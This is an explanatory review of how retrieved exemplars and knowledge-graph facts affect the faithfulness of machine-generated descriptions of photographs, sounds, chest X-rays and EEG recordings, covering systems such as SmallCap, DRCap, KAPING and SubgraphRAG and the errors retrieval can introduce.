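# Whether retrieved exemplars and knowledge-graph facts make generated descriptions more faithful

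## What is a faithful description, and what does retrieval add to the prompt?

A suitably equipped language model can write a caption or report for a photograph, a sound clip, an X-ray, the electrical trace of a heartbeat or a recording of brain activity. One common way to improve that text without retraining the model is retrieval-augmented prompting. A program searches a store for material related to the input and adds what it finds to the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it starts to write. The added material is usually either descriptions of similar past cases or general facts from a structured store called a knowledge graph.

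*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MIMIC-CXR, a database of chest X-rays with their radiologists' reports. The radiologist's report for study 51856263 lists no disease. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, also named no disease when the researchers gave it the X-ray. They then added the reports of three patients with similar X-rays to the prompt. The model's new report included a lung lesion, which was mentioned in the other patients' reports but not in the radiologist's report for this X-ray.

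Material for such a prompt can come from three sources, of which the image itself is the most direct. An encoder, a neural network that turns an image into numbers, supplies the model with a compressed version of the picture. *AR-RRG* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a system for chest X-rays, compresses the image into 16 "visual tokens", which the language model processes alongside the words of the prompt. Software can also measure the image and put the results into words. *PerFact* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for brain scans. One of its stroke studies has 496 image slices, but only three fit into the prompt, so a separate program analyses all 496 and writes a single sentence of findings.

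Another source is the reports of similar patients. Each is an exemplar, meaning a description from a past case that is shown in the prompt, either alone or paired with its signal. The last source is general medical knowledge, often written as triples such as (opacity, suggestive of, atelectasis). An opacity is a pale patch on the image, and atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung.

### Faithful, factual, fluent, adequate

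The *signal* is the thing being described, whether it is an image, a sound, a scan or a time series. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the signal supports every statement in a description. *Factuality* is agreement with the world at large. Suppose the report on the healthy chest contained the sentence "Opacities at the base of the lung often suggest atelectasis." The sentence is factual because it is medically correct, but unfaithful because the X-ray shows no opacity to support it. A doctor who reads it in a patient's report will reasonably assume that there is an opacity to worry about. "There is a lesion in the left lung" is worse, because the X-ray contradicts it.

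*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes faithfulness from factuality in models that describe images, but it draws the line differently. If a model calls COVID-damaged lungs healthy, the survey counts this as a failure of factuality, because recognising the damage takes medical knowledge. Under the definitions above, it is a failure of faithfulness, because the description contradicts what is in the image, even if it takes expertise to notice.

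*Fluency* is how well a text reads, and it is almost no guide to either property. Sun and colleagues show released medical models placing a tumour of the right frontal lobe in the left half of the brain, or describing chest organs in a report on a brain scan, all in well-formed clinical prose. *Adequacy* is a judge's rating of whether a text conveys the right content, which overlaps with faithfulness but is not the same. If a patient has pneumonia and the whole report reads "The heart is of normal size," the report is useless even though it may be perfectly faithful. Conversely, a judge may give a good overall rating to a report that covers the pneumonia well but also mentions a catheter the patient does not have.

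Researchers commonly call unfaithful or invented content *hallucination* and divide it into two types, a distinction that goes back to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020). *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. Three trained annotators examined five summaries for each of 500 articles, four by machines and one by the journalist, and marked every span that the article did not support. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material that is in the source. For example, one article named Sadiq Khan as a candidate's likely rival for mayor of London, and a summary called Khan a "former London mayor". An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material from outside the source. Another summary of the same article dated the election to 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article.

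More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations of one type or the other. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of those were wrong. Extrinsic content could in principle add useful background, but it rarely did in the systems tested. Those systems were small by present standards, so the percentages should not be applied to current models, though the distinction between the two types remains useful.

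Its wording has since changed. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the version now in general use, in which an intrinsic error contradicts the source and an extrinsic error adds something the source can neither confirm nor rule out. For summaries, the two wordings mostly pick out the same errors, but with retrieval they can classify the same error differently. The lung lesion in study 51856263 is extrinsic by the 2020 definition because it came from outside the image, but intrinsic by the later one because it contradicts the image. The later wording is more useful here because it concerns how a statement relates to the signal, regardless of where the statement came from. From here on, *intrinsic* means that the signal contradicts the statement, and *extrinsic* means that the signal does not support it.

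Extrinsic errors in X-ray reports are often mundane. For example, radiologists often write "unchanged since the previous examination," but a single image cannot support that claim. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), physicians checked machine-written reports on 22 examinations. They found unsupported comparisons over time in 20 cases with a baseline system and in 9 with a system that weighs retrieved evidence against the image.

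### How a program finds "similar" material

A computer cannot compare two X-rays as a radiologist would. It compares their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder computes from an image or a text, and engineers train the encoder so that related items end up with similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

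The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If each list is treated as an arrow, the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on their directions. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, with two numbers per list instead of the usual hundreds, an X-ray at (3, 4) and a report at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while the same X-ray and a report at (4, −3) score 0. The program ranks everything in the store by this score and keeps the top few items, called the "top $k$".

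Some encoders place images and text in a shared space, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence. *LLaVA Needs More Knowledge* (Hamza, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) uses one such encoder, MedCLIP, to retrieve the medical triples nearest to a chest X-ray.

X-rays that are close in this space share features that the encoder captures, but those features may not reflect disease. Idoko and colleagues tested 100 X-rays, 28 of which had no disease label. For 24 of those 28, at least one of the three nearest neighbours was abnormal. The researchers' explanation is that body shape and the way the picture was taken dominate the embedding, while a small lesion barely changes it. Their store held only 400 cases, and they concede that a larger one would probably do better. But even in a larger store, two chests can look much alike and differ in the disease that a report needs to record.

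*Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) describes a knowledge graph as a network whose nodes are entities and whose edges are the relationships between them. Each edge, together with the two nodes it joins, makes one triple of subject, relation and object. Outside medicine, a typical triple is (mushroom, AtLocation, forest). Many medical triples come from reports on patients. For *RadGraph* (Jain and Agrawal, 2021), board-certified radiologists marked up 500 chest X-ray reports, which yielded 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. A model trained on these annotations then processed 220,763 more reports.

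This origin makes facts harder to distinguish from exemplars. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Matters*, separate *general* knowledge, which is the same set of triples for every image, from *specific* knowledge, which their program extracts for each image from the reports of similar patients. As general knowledge, "effusion, located at, pleural" is harmless because it only records that an effusion, a build-up of fluid, occurs in the lining of the lungs, but as specific knowledge it records another patient's diagnosis. Hamza and colleagues prefer triples to whole reports partly for privacy, since a triple drops the details that could identify a patient, though it keeps the finding.

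Last, the model that receives all this may be *frozen*, meaning that its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are not changed. LLaVA-1.5 was frozen in the lung-lesion case. The models in the systems from Zhang et al., Sun et al. and Hamza et al. all get some further training on medical reports, so they could learn how to use retrieved text. A frozen model gets no such training and has to rely on the wording of the prompt.

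### Where the method came from

Retrieval-augmented generation began with questions about text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) joined a retriever to a generator, a language model called BART. The researchers split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed an embedding for each. For every question, the retriever fetched the closest passages, and BART received the question paired with each passage. The system combined BART's predictions across passages, giving more weight to those the retriever scored higher. Unlike retrieval-augmented prompting in the strict sense, this method involved training, since the researchers tuned BART and the part of the retriever that encodes questions.

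Retrieval was expected to reduce invention by putting facts in the prompt that the model would otherwise have to guess. A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, where people can neither inspect it nor easily correct it, and when a fact is missing the model produces a plausible sentence anyway. In an early test, human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, one from the retrieval system and one from BART alone, and found the retrieval system's question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. Agrawal and colleagues make a similar case for knowledge graphs. They attribute hallucination mainly to gaps in a model's knowledge, and argue that precise, structured facts fill such gaps better than loosely relevant documents do.

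Lewis and colleagues had judges rate factuality, and counted a statement as factual if trusted external sources could corroborate it. This is factuality in the sense above, and there is little else to require of a quiz question.

### Evidence about this case and evidence about other cases

In text question answering, the retrieved passage is usually the evidence. *Graph-based Approaches and Functionalities in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how Albert Einstein and Marcel Grossmann worked together on general relativity. The system retrieves a triple recording that Grossmann introduced Riemannian geometry to Einstein. If the triple is correct, it is part of the answer, and the model only needs to repeat it.

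No retrieved text stands in that relation to an X-ray, because the evidence is the image itself. Another patient's report is evidence about that other patient, and a triple is evidence about what tends to be true of patients in general. A knowledge gap also explains the errors less well here. A model that misdescribes a healthy chest may have plenty of medical knowledge, but it lacks a reliable account of that particular chest, which no library contains.

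Sun and colleagues estimated the effect of the added text by training the same model on the same brain scans several times, changing only what was added to the prompt. They scored 130 test reports by how well their medical terms matched those in the reference reports (an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match). The model scored 0.644 with images alone and 0.639 with general medical knowledge, which is no real difference, since repeated runs differ by about 0.01. Similar patients' reports raised the score to 0.718, and the sentence of findings computed from the patient's own scan raised it to 0.775. This order is consistent with evidence about the case helping more than evidence about similar cases, which helps more than evidence about typical ones. The 0.718 probably overstates the benefit of exemplars a little, because choosing them already used some information about the scan. The program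 searched for similar reports using the sentence of findings, and only among patients with the same family of disease.

Zhang and colleagues explicitly use similar cases as evidence of diseases that their lesion detector may have missed. Their program takes the $k$ most similar past X-rays and computes, for each disease, the share of those patients who had it. If seven of ten neighbours had an effusion, the score is 0.7. Any disease above a threshold joins the list of findings to look for, which is a sensible starting guess when the image is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues are also careful to limit how this guess is used. A disease inferred this way can influence which past report serves as a template, but it is not used to retrieve descriptive phrases, because it doesn't correspond to anything detected in the image. Even so, a template chosen to match an inferred effusion will normally describe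 an effusion, so the model still receives a description of something that was not detected in the image.

A model should abandon a starting guess when the image contradicts it, but putting the guess in a prompt doesn't guarantee that it will. Sun and colleagues label their exemplars as coming from similar prior cases and not from the patient under study, so the model at least has that information. The hard case is a *conflict*, where the retrieved text contradicts the signal. A question-answering system is generally right to trust a retrieved passage over its own memory, because the passage was retrieved to supply what memory lacks. When a model that describes signals defers to retrieved text in the same way, it produces errors like the lung lesion in study 51856263, which is wholly faithful to the retrieved reports but false of the patient.

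## How are exemplars found and placed in the prompt?

Most systems that put past descriptions into a prompt follow the same few steps, and *SmallCap*, an early image captioner, is a simple example. Ramos, Martins and colleagues (2022) built it by connecting two existing frozen models, the image encoder CLIP and the language model GPT-2. They trained only the connecting layers, about 7 million of the system's 218 million weights. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, but captioning systems published in 2025 still use SmallCap's prompt almost word for word.

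### From signal to prompt

To represent signals and texts in a shared space, researchers usually use a pretrained encoder, such as CLIP for images or CLAP for audio. Each consists of two networks, one for signals and one for text, trained together on a large collection of signals paired with descriptions. Training raises the cosine similarity between a signal and its own description and lowers it between that signal and other descriptions.

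A program embeds every stored description in advance and stores the embeddings in an index, a structure that makes nearby items quick to find. SmallCap used the training captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs with captions written by people, and the index takes up 2.2 GB. A larger index, built from captions of web images, takes up 49 GB. To save time with the larger index, the program divides the captions into clusters and searches only the 16 clusters nearest to the new image, so it can miss a close match in another cluster.

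The program embeds each new image, ranks the stored captions by cosine similarity and keeps the top $k$. It copies them into a fixed template that begins "Similar images show" and ends "This image shows", and GPT-2 continues from there. The whole process took 0.22 seconds per image on average, compared with 0.19 seconds without retrieval.

Suppose the new image shows a brown dog asleep on a red sofa and the store holds three captions. The scores here are invented.

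| Stored caption | Similarity to the photograph |
|---|---|
| a dog sleeping on a couch | 0.82 |
| a cat curled up on a red sofa | 0.74 |
| a man riding a large wave | 0.11 |

With $k=2$, the prompt reads: "Similar images show a dog sleeping on a couch, a cat curled up on a red sofa. This image shows". The second caption correctly mentions a red sofa but wrongly mentions a cat. The program scores whole captions, so it cannot keep the sofa and drop the cat. GPT-2 also receives the photograph through the connecting layers, and this is its only basis for leaving out the cat.

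### What to search, and how much to show

Ramos and colleagues tested SmallCap with different numbers of retrieved captions, using CIDEr to score the results. CIDEr measures how much wording a caption shares with captions people wrote for the same image, giving extra weight to distinctive phrases, and scores can exceed 100. It reflects correct content only indirectly, so it is a rough guide to faithfulness. SmallCap scored 113.4 with one retrieved caption, 116.0 with two, 117.5 with three and 117.9 with four, and the score stopped rising beyond that.

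The choice of search encoder made a bigger difference. Scores ranged from 109.5 to 117.9 across four versions of CLIP. The version that was best at finding captions did badly when it also encoded the picture for GPT-2, so SmallCap uses one image encoder for searching and another for describing.

The order of the captions in the prompt hardly affects SmallCap's score. In *Understanding Retrieval Robustness for Retrieval-Augmented Image Captioning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found that reversing the four captions lowered the score from 116.4 to 115.8, and shuffling them lowered it to 116.2. Other researchers have found language models quite sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt, so this stability may not carry over to models without SmallCap's training.

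SmallCap compares the new image directly with stored text, so its store needs no images and can hold any sentence that might help. Ramos and colleagues added captions written for videos, and scores on photographs improved. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (Sarto, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) instead finds the stored images most similar to the new one and takes their captions. This requires paired images and captions, but comparing images with images avoids a known weakness of shared spaces, the modality gap, where embeddings of signals and texts do not line up exactly. But the program never checks the caption against the new image, so the caption may describe the detail in which the two pictures differ, as happened with the neighbours of the healthy chest X-rays that Idoko and colleagues tested.

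*DualCap* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs both searches. The four captions closest to the image go into the prompt as usual. The program also extracts up to 12 keywords from the captions of the three most similar images, and a small trained network mixes these into the numerical representation of the new image. DualCap scored 123.6 on COCO against SmallCap's 119.7, but the extra network also gave it more weights to train, so the second search may not account for the whole gain. Mixing keywords into the image representation looks risky for faithfulness because nothing marks them as coming from other images, whereas the words "similar images" in the prompt at least show that the captions describe something else.

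### Showing the earlier signal as well

A prompt like SmallCap's contains the earlier captions but not the earlier pictures, so the model cannot see how those pictures differed from the new one. The alternative is to show each earlier picture with its caption or label. *RAICL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It plotted four-second stretches of EEG as 18 coloured traces stacked one above another, and asked general-purpose models that accept images whether each plot showed a seizure. The prompt contained four earlier plots with their labels, two with a seizure and two without, followed by the new plot. The models were asked for a label rather than a description, but the same retrieval could be used for either.

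For the plots without a seizure, the program uses the patient's own earlier recordings. It embeds each plot $I_j$ with CLIP's image encoder $f$ and averages the $n$ results:

$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(I_j)$$

The program then picks the two plots whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to $c$. These are typical of this patient's ordinary brain activity, which varies a good deal from person to person. The researchers assume that no labelled seizure of the patient is available, so the seizure examples come from other patients. The program finds each other patient's most typical seizure plot in the same way, then takes the two most similar to the new plot. Choosing only among typical plots excludes unusual recordings that happen to resemble the new one.

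Randomly chosen examples helped Gemini-3-Flash only modestly. Careful selection raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on seizures and on non-seizures) by more than ten percentage points on average over random choice. The full system reached 82.1% on recordings of children and 70.1% on recordings of newborns, about the same as the best image classifiers the researchers trained for the task (81.8% and 70.0%). Two open models did worse. Some of the benefit probably comes from using the patient's own recordings. A system that describes chest X-rays could similarly use a patient's earlier scans, if there are any.

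### When training rewards copying

An exemplar can also be too similar. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DRCap*, discovered this while building a system that describes sounds. Captioned recordings are scarce, so they trained it on captions alone. During training, CLAP's text encoder embeds a caption, and a language model, Vicuna-7B, learns to reconstruct the caption from that embedding. When the finished system runs, CLAP's audio encoder takes the place of the text encoder. Since CLAP puts a sound close to its description, the language model should be able to read the sound's embedding much as it read the caption's. (The modality gap gets in the way here too, so the program first replaces the audio embedding with a weighted average of the caption embeddings nearest to it. Without this step the CIDEr score fell from 70.5 to 31.2.)

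The prompt also contained similar captions from a store. During training, the program searched for them with the embedding of the caption that the model had to produce, so the top results were close paraphrases of the answer. The model learned to repeat one of them instead of using the embedding, which took the place of the audio. This works well in training but badly afterwards, because a real recording comes without a caption. The program has to search with the audio itself, and the captions it finds fit less well.

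The remedy was to use less similar captions as exemplars during training. The program picks up to three at random from those with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.85. Suppose the model has to reconstruct "a dog barks while rain falls", and the store contains "a dog is barking in the rain" at 0.94, "a dog barks and a car drives past" at 0.81, and "a crowd applauds" at 0.20 (these scores are also invented). An ordinary search would rank the first caption highest, which would give away the answer. Only the second falls within the range. It correctly mentions the dog but adds a car and leaves out the rain, so the model has to use the embedding to produce the correct caption.

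In use, the program drops the range and takes the three most similar captions from a store of 450,000, because they can no longer give away the answer and are likely to be the most informative.

On AudioCaps, a standard set of captioned sounds, the full system scored 70.5, a small gain over the 69.2 it scored without retrieved captions. Training it on the most similar captions lowered the score to 59.5, so retrieval with poorly chosen training captions was considerably worse than no retrieval. On SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions and so comes closer to measuring content, the system scored slightly higher without retrieval, at 18.4 against 18.0.

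SmallCap's training has a milder form of the same problem. Li, Li and colleagues found that, with four retrieved captions per image, words appearing in more than half of them were also in the human caption in 99% of training examples, so a model that repeats such words is nearly always right. They tried a similar remedy, drawing the training captions at random from the seven most similar, and then tested the model with captions from unrelated images. The remedy raised the score from 73.2 to 98.9 with one caption in the prompt, but only from 70.1 to 73.1 with four. With well-matched captions, it made little difference either way. Copying in a finished system has to be measured directly, because a system can copy a lot from its exemplars and still get a high CIDEr score.

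### What does an exemplar convey?

A retrieved caption provides a format, such as one short sentence in the present tense, as well as vocabulary, and it contains claims about another picture. Only the claims can make the generated description less faithful. Copying the phrase "pleural effusion" from another patient's report does no harm if this patient has one.

SmallCap's results are evidence that exemplars supply at least vocabulary. Ramos and colleagues replaced the COCO captions in the store with captions from VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people, and the score on VizWiz images rose from 34.5 to 47.7 with no further training. With COCO captions in the prompt, SmallCap described one photograph as a plate of food on a table. With VizWiz captions, it correctly named a can of Swanson chicken broth, although "Swanson" appears nowhere in the COCO training captions. But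 the brand name is also a claim about what the photograph shows, and all four captions in the prompt mention Swanson. The same captions might well have led to the same answer if the can had been from another maker.

In another, more worrying test, they trained a version of SmallCap with the image blanked out, so GPT-2 had only the retrieved captions to go on. It scored 90.1, against 117.3 for the complete system. The most similar caption, used unchanged as the answer, scored 65.5. So the complete system does use the image, but a language model can also get a respectable score by combining captions people wrote for similar pictures.

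*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known experiment on whether language models learn a task from the examples in a prompt, concluded, however, that examples work mainly by showing what the inputs and answers look like, and that the model can already get from one to the other. The researchers gave models 16 solved examples of a task, such as sentences labelled positive or negative, and then replaced the labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, and for models of up to 175 billion weights, performance mostly fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. When the researchers removed either the sentences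 or the labels altogether, the examples were generally no better than none.

If this were true of descriptions, wrong claims in an exemplar would be fairly harmless, because the model would copy only its style. Min and colleagues suspected that something similar might hold for generated text, but they tested only classification and multiple choice. They also acknowledge a reply by Kim and colleagues, who found that systematically reversing the labels lowers performance substantially. Performance may drop without the models learning the reversed rule. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares correct labels with reversed ones, such as "negative" for every positive sentence, and finds that small models cannot adopt the reversal.

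Newer experiments suggest that the original result applies even less widely. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), the label of a single example made a significant difference to some models and none to another. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that rewording the example inputs, while keeping every answer correct, could substantially reduce performance on sentiment, logic and mathematics problems, particularly in smaller models.

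The result most relevant to retrieval comes from *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), which gave six models eight examples each and asked them to label descriptions as "dog" or "cat". With a balanced mix of labels, the models correctly labelled between 51% and 86% of the dogs. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", they correctly labelled at most 12%, and four of the six got none right. The drop was abrupt for Qwen3-8B, the largest of the six, which still got 42% right with seven "cat" examples but 0% with eight. In another test, the examples carried nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", and the models gave "dog" a probability of less than 0.2%. Liu's explanation is that a model treats the labels in the examples as the complete list of permitted answers. On this account, random labels do little harm because the right answer is still on the list.

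A search for similar cases tends to produce this kind of uniform set. If the three nearest X-rays all show an effusion, all three reports in the prompt will too, and if Liu's finding extends to descriptions, the model will find it hard to write "no effusion". RAICL avoids this by always including two examples of each class. Liu's models are small, with at most 8 billion weights, and the main results come from models not trained to follow instructions. The effect was much weaker in instruction-trained models used with their normal chat format, though not in every model family.

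Li, Li and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of the random-label test for descriptions when they prompted SmallCap with unrelated captions, which had the right format but described other pictures. SmallCap scored 70.1 with four unrelated captions and 120.1 with the four most similar ones. Ramos and colleagues got 112.6 from a version of the same size that used no retrieval. Wrong captions were therefore far worse than no captions, whereas wrong labels in Min and colleagues' experiment left most of the benefit of examples in place. The comparison is not quite fair, because SmallCap had been trained to rely on its captions and most of Min and colleagues' models had no comparable training. Still, a caption contains many more claims than a one-word label, and a model can repeat any of them.

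One response is to use only parts of the retrieved captions. In *DIR*, Wu, Zhong and Sun (2024) argue that captions are often too detailed to suit a different image. Their system breaks the retrieved captions into objects, actions and environments, and keeps only the most frequent terms. This removes details that appear in only one caption, but keeps a false detail that most of them share. In *RACap*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) also preserve the relations between things. Their program turns the caption "a man standing next to a giraffe at the zoo" into (a man, standing, a giraffe, at the zoo). On Flickr30k, another standard photograph collection, combining whole captions with the image representation raised the CIDEr score from 65.1 to 66.6. Using only the extracted relations raised it to 68.8, and using both raised it to 69.7. But the extracted relations still describe a different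 image, just as a triple from another patient's report describes a different case, and the new picture may not contain a giraffe.

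## How are knowledge-graph facts chosen and written into the prompt?

A general knowledge graph holds facts about individual things, such as cranes or rivers, so a program usually has to identify what is in the picture before it can look anything up, and a mistake in this step affects every later one. Exemplars, by contrast, describe whole images, so a program can search for them with an embedding of the whole image.

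### From photograph to prompt

Suppose a photograph shows a crane, the long-legged bird, on the bank of a river. (The draft, triples and scores in this example are invented.) The program first needs a list of *entities*, the things a graph might have facts about. It can get them from an object detector, or have the model draft a description and take the nouns from it. Here the draft is "a crane standing on a bank". If the bird is actually a heron, which looks a lot like a crane, the prompt will contain facts about the wrong bird.

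The next step is *entity linking*, which matches each name to a node in the graph. "Crane" could match the node for the bird or the one for the machine, and "bank" could mean a riverside or a financial institution. A program can often choose between senses by looking at the surrounding words, but that doesn't help much here, because "a crane standing on a bank" could also describe building work in a city centre. The program needs the picture to tell which senses are meant. Suppose it uses the picture and picks the right two nodes.

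It then collects the triples attached to these nodes and ranks them, for example by the cosine similarity between each triple and the draft.

| Triple | Similarity to the draft |
|---|---|
| (crane, AtLocation, wetland) | 0.71 |
| (river bank, PartOf, river) | 0.66 |
| (crane, Eats, frog) | 0.52 |
| (crane, SymbolOf, longevity) | 0.31 |

With $k=3$, the program drops the last triple. It turns the other three into text (*verbalisation*) and inserts them into the prompt, which might read: "These facts may be relevant. Cranes live in wetlands. A river bank is part of a river. Cranes eat frogs. Describe the photograph."

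There is no frog in the picture, so if the model writes "a crane hunting for frogs", the description is unfaithful even though the program found the right bird and a correct fact about it. The graph may also lack a useful fact, such as that cranes often rest on one leg, which would help the model interpret the posture. A missing triple puts nothing false in the prompt, but a program that always keeps the top three will include a less relevant one instead.

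Some systems, such as Hamza and colleagues' system for X-rays, skip the first two steps and compare the signal directly with whole triples. This avoids linking errors, but the nearest triple can still be wrong for the case.

### KAPING, a simple early method

*Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) applied the same steps to questions in text. Its system, KAPING, needs no training. For the question "Who is the author of Lady Susan?", it finds the node for *Lady Susan* and collects every triple attached to it. An existing sentence encoder embeds the question and the triples, and the program keeps the ten triples most similar to the question. It lists them above the question as raw triples, such as (Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen), with the most similar ones nearest the question. A line at the top introduces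 them as facts meaningful for answering the question.

Ranking is necessary because well-known entities have many triples. In WebQSP, a standard question set, 27% of questions name entities that together have more than 1,000 triples. Most of the models tested came close to their best results with only five or ten triples, and the OPT models got much worse with 15 or 30.

Across 11 language models, KAPING raised average accuracy on WebQSP from 29.6% to 47.9% using Freebase, a large general-purpose graph. A response counted as correct if it contained the name of a correct answer. Ten random triples about the same entities raised accuracy to 37.2%, so choosing relevant triples accounted for much of the gain. On Mintaka, a set of more complex questions, the average rose only from 26.2% to 32.3%, and the largest model, GPT-3, barely improved (56.3% to 56.9%). These models are far weaker than current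 ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

The experiments are still useful because they show how much each kind of error can lower performance. In the main tests, the program received the correct entities from the dataset. When Baek and colleagues used entity-linking software instead, the share of Mintaka questions that the collected triples could answer fell from 40% to 22%. The accuracy of OPT-2.7B, one of the smaller models, fell from 32.9% to 26.9%, which was still above the 19.8% it scored without any facts.

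KAPING also missed many answers because it collects only triples directly attached to an entity in the question. Including triples one step further out would have made 62% of Mintaka questions answerable instead of 40%. But the ranking often failed to place an answer near the top among so many candidates, so the top ten triples contained one for only 26.7% of questions, up from 25.4%.

When none of the ten retrieved triples contained the answer, GPT-3 did worse than it did with no facts. The researchers then changed the introductory line to say that the facts "might be" meaningful. This raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 42.8% to 51.4% when the answer was missing from the triples, and lowered it only from 74.2% to 72.9% when the answer was there. The change seems well worth making for descriptions, where most retrieved facts are at best possibly relevant.

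Baek and colleagues also tried adding worked examples to the facts. With three examples, the accuracy of T0-11B, a model trained on many kinds of prompts, fell from 58.7% to 43.5%, and that of OPT-6.7B fell from 53.3% to 50.3%. They suspect that the examples distracted the models because they had little to do with the question. It is unclear whether better-chosen examples would also lower accuracy, but the benefits of facts and examples evidently aren't simply additive.

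### Finding facts further away

KAPING ranks triples by their wording, which works poorly when the useful triple is two steps from anything the question mentions. *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024) gives the example of a question about the most famous painting by a contemporary of Michelangelo and Raphael. One triple might link Michelangelo to Leonardo da Vinci and another might link Leonardo to the *Mona Lisa*, but the second mentions neither Michelangelo nor Raphael.

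Their system, SubgraphRAG, adds information about distance. A small neural network scores each triple near the question's entities, using embeddings of the question and of the triple's three parts, together with numbers that record how far its subject and object are from those entities. To compute these numbers, the program gives an entity $e$ the value $s_e^{(0)}=1$ if the question names it and 0 otherwise. In each round, the entity's new value is the average of the previous values of all entities with an edge pointing to it:

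$$s_e^{(l+1)}=\operatorname{mean}\{\,s_{e'}^{(l)} : (e',r,e)\in G\,\}$$

Here $G$ is the graph and $r$ is any relation. In a toy graph with only the chain Michelangelo → Leonardo → *Mona Lisa*, the average counts as 0 for an entity with no incoming edges. Michelangelo's values over successive rounds are then 1, 0, 0, Leonardo's are 0, 1, 0, and the painting's are 0, 0, 1. The position of the 1 shows how many steps the entity is from the question. In a real graph, most entities have several incoming edges, so many values are fractions. The program also repeats the calculation against the direction of the edges.

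Nobody has labelled which triples are relevant to each question, so Li and colleagues trained a small network to pick out the shortest paths between the question's entities and the known answers. The 100 highest-scoring triples then go into the prompt as a plain list. On two-step questions in WebQSP, these triples contained 88% of the right answers on average, compared with 25% for 100 triples chosen by similarity alone. The network adds very little time.

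Distracting facts remain a problem for newer models. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one right answer to 86.6% of WebQSP questions with SubgraphRAG's triples, 51.9% with no facts, and only 33.5% with random triples from which the researchers had removed any that contained the answer. Longer lists also have a drawback. On a harder set of questions, raising the number of triples from 100 to 500 increased the share that GPT-4o-mini gave at least one right answer to from 70.0% to 72.8%, but its score on a separate measure that penalises invented answers fell from 64.2 to 62.8.

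Another difficulty is that graphs often express a fact differently from the way people ask about it. *STEM* (Yu, Xu et al., 2026) gives the example of a question about which airport to fly into for Rome. A language model planning a search might look for a relation called "fly into", but Freebase links Rome to Ciampino airport through a relation called "nearby airports", so the search fails even though the fact is in the graph.

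STEM uses two specially trained language models to translate the question into the graph's vocabulary. For a question about where the team with the mascot Clutch the Bear plays, the first model produces two statements with blanks: the mascot of team 1 is Clutch the Bear, and the arena of team 1 is place 2. The second model rewrites each statement as a triple, using Freebase's relation names. STEM then searches the graph for a part with the same shape as the combined triples and similar content. It adds 0.5 to the similarity score of any triple in a region that a separate network has marked as promising, which keeps the search from following a misleading match. It then writes out the matching triples as connected chains.

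With GPT-4o writing the answers, STEM's first answer was right for 74.1% of the complex questions in CWQ, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o without the graph. When ordinary GPT-4o did the translating instead of the two trained models, the figure was 50.4%, so most of the improvement depends on training for this particular graph's structure. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that STEM would need new training for a different graph. Its searches also miss relevant facts. On average, they found 82% of the correct path for WebQSP questions with a single answer and 58% for those with ten or more.

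It is unclear how much of this applies to describing signals. A question shows what kind of fact would answer it, but "describe this picture" gives the program almost nothing to rank triples against except a draft or the picture. SubgraphRAG's training also requires known answers, and a description has no single answer for a path to lead to. Each extra step through the graph also leads further from the picture. Two steps from the crane might be an insect that frogs eat, and there is even less reason to expect the insect in the photograph than the frog.

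### Triples, sentences or embeddings?

The program can write the same fact in several ways. It can leave the triple as it is, (crane, AtLocation, wetland), or turn it into the sentence "Cranes live in wetlands." It can join several triples into a path, such as crane → eats → frog → eats → insect. Instead of text, it can use a network to convert part of the graph into embeddings, which enter the model alongside the words of the prompt.

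The layout of structured text matters somewhat. On *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025), models scored 0.42 on average when the graph was in JSON, a common data format that groups the facts about each entity, but only 0.34 in JSON-LD, a wordier variant that identifies entities by web addresses. A simple list of triples also did well. The differences can be much larger on artificial puzzles about the structure of a graph. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) cites work by Fatemi and colleagues in which the choice of encoding changed accuracy by 4.8% to 61.8%. But those encodings also changed the names of the entities, so the layout may not account for all of the difference.

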